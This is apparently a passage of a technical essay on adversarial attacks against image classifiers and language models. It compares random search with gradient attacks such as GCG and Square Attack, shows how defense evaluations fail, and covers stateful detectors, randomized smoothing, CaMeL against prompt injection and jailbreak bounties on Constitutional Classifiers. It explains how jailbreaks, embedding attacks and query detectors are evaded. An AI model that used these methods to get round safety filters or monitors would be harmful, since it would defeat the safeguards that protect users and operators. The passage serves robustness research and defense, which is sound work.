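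This can happen because random changes in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length. Suppose the reward $R$ has slope $g$ and curves downward equally in every direction, with curvature $c$. A copy altered by $\sigma \epsilon_i$ then scores about

$$R + \sigma\, g \cdot \epsilon_i - \tfrac{1}{2} c\, \sigma^2 \|\epsilon_i\|^2.$$

The last term can make every copy worse than the original, but it is almost identical for all of them. The differences between copies come from the middle term, which depends on the slope.

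A loop like Square Attack's, which keeps a change only if the score improves, would reject all 30 copies and make no progress. Dailey and colleagues also tried applying only the best copy's change, shrunk to the size of a normal update. This worked, but not as well as averaging. In their simplified model, averaging $N$ changes preserves the useful part of the update and divides the sideways part by $\sqrt{N}$. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Training would be extremely slow if most sideways movement did harm, so the method's success also suggests that few dimensions matter.

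### How close the errors are

Search is also easier if errors lie close to ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links a classifier's error rate on images with random noise to the distance to the nearest error.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance $D$ from the image. Add independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation $s$. The classifier makes an error when it exceeds $D$, so the error rate is $m = \Phi(-D/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

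$$D = -s\, \Phi^{-1}(m).$$

For $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The typical length of the noise in $n$ dimensions is $s\sqrt{n}$, or about 39 for an image with 150,528 pixel values. A classifier that gets 99% of such noisy images right therefore makes an error about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is.

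The formula fits real classifiers fairly well, even though their boundaries aren't flat. Ford's group compared each image's noise tolerance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, using several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Most images fell near the predicted line. For one ImageNet picture, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

We can use the same example to compare blind sampling with random search. Suppose the classifier is linear, the nearest error is 0.23 away, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.05. Blind sampling moves every value up or down by 0.05 at random, so the distance the image moves toward the boundary varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Reaching the boundary takes a move of about 4.7 standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 600,000 tries.

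Now suppose the attacker reverses the changes to a random 5% of the pixel values at each try, and keeps the result only if the image gets closer to the boundary. A typical try moves the image by

$$2 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.022,$$

either toward the boundary or away from it. Progress slows as the image gets closer, because a random reversal then tends to undo earlier gains. Even allowing for this, a rough calculation gives an error after about 60 tries. Remembering the best input so far makes the search about 10,000 times as fast, without any squares or knowledge of the model.

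The closeness of errors to the original images also explains why simple search so easily broke image defenses that mask gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defenses, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. None made the classifier more accurate on these images, which suggests that the defenses had left the errors about as close as before.

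One important exception to this explanation is an MNIST network that Mądry's group adversarially trained. Ford's group found that the training had improved the network's robustness to small changes but not to noise, so the formula doesn't describe it. Square Attack did especially well compared with gradient attacks on MNIST networks, including this one, so its success there must have another cause, such as gradient masking or a loss with many small peaks.

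The other limit is that errors on adversarially altered images differ from ordinary test errors. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people would also find hard. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only altered images that could have occurred in the task, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how close the nearest adversarial error is.

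Close errors explain why search can succeed in so few queries. But they also help gradient attacks, so they don't explain why search would beat a gradient attack that works.

### Large steps in text

Gradients are less useful for text because replacing a token is always a large step. The error in a gradient's prediction grows with the distance between the old and new tokens' embedding vectors.

Suppose each vector has only one number $v$, the loss is $(v-1)^2$, and the current token is at $v = 0$. The slope there is −2.

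| New token | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 1$ | −2 | −1 |
| $v = 3$ | −6 | +3 |

The gradient ranks the token at 3 first, although that token makes the loss worse, because the gradient doesn't capture the loss's later upward turn. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models mishandle, deals with this problem by searching only near the current token.

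*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of the tokens on GCG's shortlist with the actual changes in loss for 640 samples. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. GCG compensates by checking the exact losses of its candidates, as does an earlier attack described in the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

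That low figure covers only tokens that the gradient had already selected, so it doesn't show that the gradient is useless. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives a fuller picture from a task that isn't an attack. The researchers looked for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature (a pattern of internal activity that may represent a single concept) in Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Among candidates from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, helpful swaps were also more common among the better-ranked tokens.

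Cardoso and colleagues also compared GCG with BEAST, a gradient-free method that builds text by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG did better on 56.4% of 486 features. A method combining ideas from the two did better than GCG on 70.4% of the features and better than BEAST on 84.0%, which suggests that gradient-based and gradient-free search find different things.

A gradient over tokens is a weak guide, so an attacker on text loses much less by giving it up than an attacker on images would. The gradient still helps, so this explanation predicts that simple search will come close to gradient-based attacks but not beat them. This fits the attack results in *PAL*, where removing the gradient lowered the success rate on Llama-2 by 16 percentage points.

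### Selection and tuning

Published comparisons may also favor search. Papers about new attacks usually report success, and few researchers write up a simple attack that failed. Researchers also know their own method best and tend to spend more time tuning it than tuning its rivals.

There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The clearest example is Square Attack's comparison with Bandits. Andriushchenko's group found that the Bandits software chose its test images without the preprocessing that the classifiers needed. Once they fixed this, Bandits failed on 2.0% of the images for VGG-16, compared with 8.4% in its original paper. Without the fix, Square Attack's advantage would have looked much larger. The group took some other rivals' results from the original papers, where similar mistakes could remain. In another example, adding GCG's missing space raised the success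 rate on Llama-2 by 20 percentage points.

An equal budget can also be hard to define. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares GCG with the RandomToken baseline, which replaces the entire suffix with random tokens at each iteration. Each RandomToken iteration takes much less computation, so it gets many more iterations. This is reasonable, but the result can depend on whether researchers count iterations, queries or computation. RandomToken also doesn't build on its best suffix, so it tests blind sampling rather than random search.

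For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They considered existing gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended other methods, which helps explain why search and reinforcement learning account for most of their results. Choosing attacks this way was a good test of whether the defenses could fail, but it provides little evidence about which kind of attack is best.

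A small calculation gives an idea of how much selective publication could matter. Suppose search and gradients are equally good, the measured difference between them varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and researchers publish only when search comes out ahead. The average published advantage would then be

$$5 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 4$$

percentage points. That could account for some of the closer results. It can't account for the masked MNIST network, where Square Attack beat PGD by more than 30 points.

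Selective publication can't produce a false break either, because an adversarial example is a real error however many failed attacks went unpublished. But it can make search look more generally effective than it is. Studies that run a fixed set of attacks on many targets are less affected. Among these, Croce and Hein's work on image classifiers and *Claudini* on language models both found that gradient-based attacks did better overall.

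### Where search loses

Blind sampling misses very rare failures, and random search misses them too if the score doesn't change until a failure happens, as with the simulated humanoid that almost never fell. Cardoso's group had a similar difficulty with features that may respond to only one token in the vocabulary, because a text without that token gives almost no hint of what is missing.

Yes-or-no feedback causes trouble even when success is less rare. If two candidates each succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance that they get the same result is

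$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.1\%$, a comparison has a 99.8% chance of being a tie. Malladi and colleagues measured the effect of coarser feedback by training the same model twice on each task, once using the exact loss and once using only its accuracy. On a sentiment task, the model reached 93.3% with the exact loss and 92.7% with accuracy alone. On a task of sorting questions by type, it reached 94.3% with the exact loss but only 68.6% with accuracy alone.

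Yes-or-no rewards may hurt search less than some researchers have thought. Earlier work suggested that search with these rewards needs about 30 candidates per step to train a language model. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that two can be enough for models that are already fairly capable. They attribute much of the earlier failure to a step that rescales the rewards by their spread. With two candidates, rescaling turns the rewards into +1 and −1 unless they tie, so a tiny accidental difference has as much influence as a large one. Ties remain a problem, and how often they occur depends on the model's accuracy, the number of test questions and how often both candidates get the same questions right.

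A tight limit on queries also favors gradients, because one gradient estimates the effect of every possible change at once. Even gradients from a different model nearly doubled the success rate in *PAL*'s test with limited queries.

Useful changes are rarer when an attack has a narrow target. On Inception v3, Square Attack needed about 23 times as many queries to produce a particular wrong label as to produce any wrong label. Random search also did badly at making language models write ten specified tokens.

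Finally, search usually loses when the gradients are accurate and lead toward an error, as on the most robust CIFAR-10 models. But when attacks rotated and shifted images, the gradients were exact yet led only to small peaks in the loss, and ten random guesses caused more errors than following the gradients.

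## What a test limited to gradient attacks can show

When gradients are accurate, gradient attacks usually do better than simple search, so it seems reasonable to test a defense with gradient attacks alone. If the attack succeeds, the adversarial example settles the matter. If it fails, the tester has to get from "the attack found no error" to "there is no error within the limit", and that step needs four more premises:

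1. The gradient leads toward an error whenever one is nearby.
2. The attack maximizes a quantity that tracks errors.
3. The attack runs for long enough.
4. The attack searches every input that a real attacker could use.

The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 include failures of the first three.

### How each premise can fail

Gradient masking can make a weak defense look robust to gradient attacks. "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" tested thirteen defenses, including k-winners-take-all, which makes a network's output jump as the input changes. This defense had appeared to keep 50% accuracy under attack. The paper's attack estimated the slope from the model's outputs at many random points around each image and followed it, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Square Attack had also exposed the defense's weakness, but was less effective even with 30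 restarts.

The second premise depends on the loss. Suppose an attack maximizes cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and has to choose between two altered images:

| Image | Correct class | First rival | Second rival | Loss | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Right |
| B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.80 | Wrong |

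The attack ranks A above B, although B is the adversarial example. Ranking them by the margin between the correct class and its closest rival would put B first. Tramèr's group advises using a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. The choice of loss can matter a great deal, as it did for one model in Croce and Hein's study.

Another of the thirteen defenses trained several networks to differ in their predictions. Its accuracy fell from 48% to 10% when Tramèr's group gave the attack more steps, and to zero when they repeated the attack and added a second attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions cases that needed a million gradient steps. It also points out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a short attack is hard to justify.

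The fourth premise depends partly on what the designers claim. If they claim robustness only to small pixel changes, an attack that rotates the image doesn't refute the claim. But that claim is narrow, because such robustness may not carry over to rotations and shifts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls such limits on attacks unrealistic but useful, because a model that fails even this restricted test will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

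A simple formula shows how much a weak attack can hide. If the true robust accuracy is $a$ and the attack finds a share $d$ of the errors that exist, the measured accuracy is

$$1 - d\,(1 - a).$$

If a defense's true accuracy is 10% and the attack finds 60% of the errors, the tester measures 46%. The tester cannot tell from that number whether the defense is good or the attack is poor.

### Warning signs

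*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by nine researchers including Carlini, Athalye and Mądry, lists checks that can help tell the two apart. Several are based on the idea that extra information or options should never make an attacker do worse, because the attacker can ignore them.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A gradient-free attack finds errors that the gradient attack missed | An attacker with gradients can also run the gradient-free attack |
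| Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed | The same, and noise is a much weaker attack |
| Images prepared on another model work better than a direct attack | Direct access should help |
| Many small steps do worse than one large step | The longer attack should be at least as strong |
| A larger perturbation limit lowers the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
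| The attack fails even with no limit | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The attack had not finished |

Some results are impossible for any defense. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A paper that reports 30% accuracy on such a task at that limit has a broken attack.

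The guide recommends making these comparisons image by image. Suppose a gradient attack and a search each succeed on half of the images. The averages match, so they raise no suspicion, but if the two halves don't overlap, the true robust accuracy is zero. For the noise check, the guide suggests trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images.

It also warns that passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defense to be strong. A useless defense could pass them all, while adversarial training by Mądry's group, one of the strongest defenses of the time, fails some. The checks detect known mistakes, so they are most informative when a defense fails one.

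A more direct check is to plant errors and see whether the attack finds them. The method comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*:

1. Take the defended classifier and replace its last layer.
2. Train the new layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the limit.
3. Run the original attack on this altered classifier.
4. Count how often it finds an error.

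Zhang and colleagues checked the attack used in the original tests of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that combines predictions from several layers and resolutions. A sound attack should pass the check nearly every time, but this one passed only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

### Lessons from the thirteen defenses

The defense designers in Tramèr's study had often reused a known fix for gradient attacks, such as BPDA or averaging over randomness, without asking whether it suited their defense. Others had built complicated attacks with a separate loss term for each component, and such attacks are hard to optimize and debug. Tramèr's group recommends starting with the simplest attack on the whole defense, finding which component makes it robust, and changing the attack to deal with that component.

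In 2024, Zhang's group plotted the loss around an image and saw sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defense's randomness. They then found that the defense's voting rule was masking the gradients. They argue that breaking a defense now mainly requires applying known methods rigorously. If so, designers could do most of this work themselves before publishing.

Outsiders rarely test a defense for the researchers who proposed it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* estimates that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones. Athalye's group took five times as long to rebuild the 2018 defenses as to attack them, which is a good reason to publish code and trained models.

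### Search alone can mislead too

A tester who relied only on search would make the same kind of mistake, and one defense shows this very clearly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed altering a classifier's scores after it has reached its answer. Let $L$ be the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. The method divides the possible margins into intervals and, in its simplest form, aims to report

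$$L' = m - (L - m),$$

where $m$ is the middle of the interval that contains $L$. With intervals of width 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 1 becomes 5. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 1 has made good progress, but the reported margin rises, so random search throws the change away. The predicted class stays the same, and the method also adjusts the scores to keep the stated confidence accurate.

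On CIFAR-10, a classifier protected by altering its scores kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model tested. But Chen and colleagues state that their method doesn't improve worst-case robustness. It leaves in place all the inputs that fool the classifier, whereas adversarial training removes some of them. A tester who used only Square Attack would miss this difference and conclude that altering the scores is the better defense. The 80.59% is still relevant to the method's intended use, which is protecting online services whose attackers see only scores.

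Randomized defenses also make search less reliable. Suppose a change improves the true score by 0.01, but the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every measurement. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the better input scores higher only 53% of the time. To make the improvement twice the standard deviation of the difference, the attacker would have to average about 800 measurements of each input. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described randomized models as the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks.

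The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is random in this way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for their best versions without adversarial training, measured against a version of AutoAttack for randomized models that uses only gradients. During development they also ran the standard version of AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. They describe the standard version as weaker against their models, and Square Attack alone can't have broken more images than that full version did.

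They gave no separate result for Square Attack, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that a test with search alone would have rated the defense at least as highly as the flawed gradient test did. Zhang's adapted gradient attacks later reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%. (They attacked 100 images on models they had trained with the official code, so the figures are uncertain by a few points.)

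The designers also argued that their model was robust because attacks on it tended to produce changes that people could recognize, such as a pear gaining the outline of two apples. Robust models often behave this way, but Zhang's group point out that a model can do so without being robust. Attacks on ME-Net, an earlier defense, also produced recognizable changes, and it had little robustness.

Attacks need checking as well. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a bug in the first attack on this defense allowed changes of up to 160/255 instead of 8/255. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so 20 stages could move a pixel by 20 times the limit. Fort also argues that many correctly limited attacks change what a person sees. Zhang's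 group agree about some of the images, such as a cat that starts to look like a dog, but not about others.

### Weaker premises for language models

The four premises are harder to satisfy for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition that an attack could maximize, that attackers are usually allowed to send any text, and that gradients are less effective on text. They also note that people were still better than automated attacks at finding the worst inputs.

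Even the measurement can be circular. If a defense blocks every reply that a model classifies as harmful, and the evaluator uses that same model as the judge, the defense gets a perfect score however many harmful replies the model misses. When a company updates a model without announcing it, nobody can repeat an earlier test. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand robustness should work on narrower, exactly defined problems and treat attacks on real products as a separate kind of research. They acknowledge the opposing view that jailbreaks may be simpler in one respect, since a model only has to avoid certain behavior, while an image classifier has to get every class right.

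One kind of gradient attack avoids the difficulty with text by directly changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. An evaluator with the model's weights can set them to values that no real token has, so the input is continuous, like an image, and gradients work well again. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate this way against Circuit Breakers, compared with 52% for best-of-N.

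The 100% success rate shows that the model can still produce harmful answers, which a search over text might easily have missed. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to a hosted service, because a user who can only type cannot send the inputs this attack uses. The attack is realistic for a model with public weights.

### Making search more expensive

Several defenses leave the errors in place and try to make them impractical to find. The simplest, a limit on queries, works against slow attacks such as GenAttack. But according to Chen's 2022 paper, the best score-based attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy within 100 queries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a limit of 100 tries per request would have roughly halved the success rate of best-of-N. That is a real improvement, but ordinary users would notice a much stricter limit.

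A service can also hide its scores and return only the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, attacks then need thousands of queries instead of dozens, but users lose the confidence scores they use to judge when to distrust the classifier. Returning altered scores is a compromise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a recent version without randomness, and reports no loss of ordinary accuracy and an increase of about 15% in inference time.

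Another approach is to detect the search itself. Random search sends long series of nearly identical inputs, so a service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent input and flag accounts whose inputs match too often. This works well against standard attacks, but results against adaptive ones have been poor. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports that adapted attacks raised success rates against several such detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

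False alarms are a serious problem if a flag leads to an account ban. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a detector catches 99% of attackers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 99 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so more than 90% of the bans are mistakes. Some honest users also send nearly identical inputs, such as video frames or small revisions of one question. A provider could have people review flagged accounts before banning them, which costs more but is much safer.

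*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that anyone who proposes a detector publish the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs rejected at every possible threshold. The share of harmless inputs rejected matters because a filter can also block a lot of ordinary work, as the Protect AI and PIGuard filters did.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic safety check for language models, which keeps an attacker from resampling the verdict. In one of their tests, a screening classifier prevented most of the losses over 100 tries, which is good evidence that screening helps. But they did not measure the extra delay, computation or refusals of harmless requests.

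These defenses are worth having on a public service if the operator judges them by how much effort a successful attack takes. Accuracy under a fixed number of queries is the wrong measure, because a more patient or more skillful attacker may use those queries differently.

### Guarantees

A proof avoids the problem of failed attacks altogether. The most widely applicable method for image classifiers is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if noisy copies get a certain answer with probability $p > 1/2$, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

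$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the formula that Ford's group used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, and it was only approximate there because it assumed a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same formula gives a guarantee.

The operator can't know $p$ exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed radius is then about 1.23. This takes 1,000 runs of the classifier for one image, and a classifier that has to work on very noisy images usually makes more mistakes on clean ones.

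The guarantee also ensures only that the answer won't change, not that it is right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that a proof about a set of test images doesn't cover other images. However, an operator using smoothing can compute a new radius for each new image. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defenses called Shadow Attack. Such attacks don't invalidate a correct proof, because an image can look almost unchanged to a person and still lie outside the limit that the proof covers.

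*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough to counter the range of attacks on deployed systems that handle both images and text. Adversarial training holds up in tests, but it is harder to apply to larger models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of change to the input.

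For prompt injection, CaMeL gives a different kind of guarantee by limiting what injected text can do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the security rules. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model recognizing an attack.

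Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that their system, CaMeL, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers which actions the assistant takes and where data can go. It doesn't ensure that the assistant will summarize a misleading email accurately, and it is only as good as the rules written for the system.

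### How laboratories test now

AI companies can't prove much about a general-purpose chatbot, so they mostly rely on varied attacks, repeated attempts and outside testers. One of the best-documented examples is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

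Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype with a bug bounty that offered outsiders up to \$15,000 for breaking it. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. The bounty was a much broader test than any single algorithm, but success required detailed answers to all ten questions, so some participants may still have obtained harmful answers.

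The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic therefore built a second version and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

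In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of this version with eight levels of questions. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype's resistance to thousands of hours of attacks was therefore poor evidence that its more usable successor would resist them too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

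Anthropic publishes prompt injection success rates for repeated attempts, which are much more useful to an operator than a single-attempt score because the operator can compare the number of attempts with what the service would allow. These rates still depend on the attacks the testers chose. A stronger test would try gradient attacks, search and human attackers on the same targets, and count a target as broken if any of them succeeded. Gradient attacks require the model's weights, so for most commercial models only the developer, or an outside tester with the developer's permission, could run the full test.
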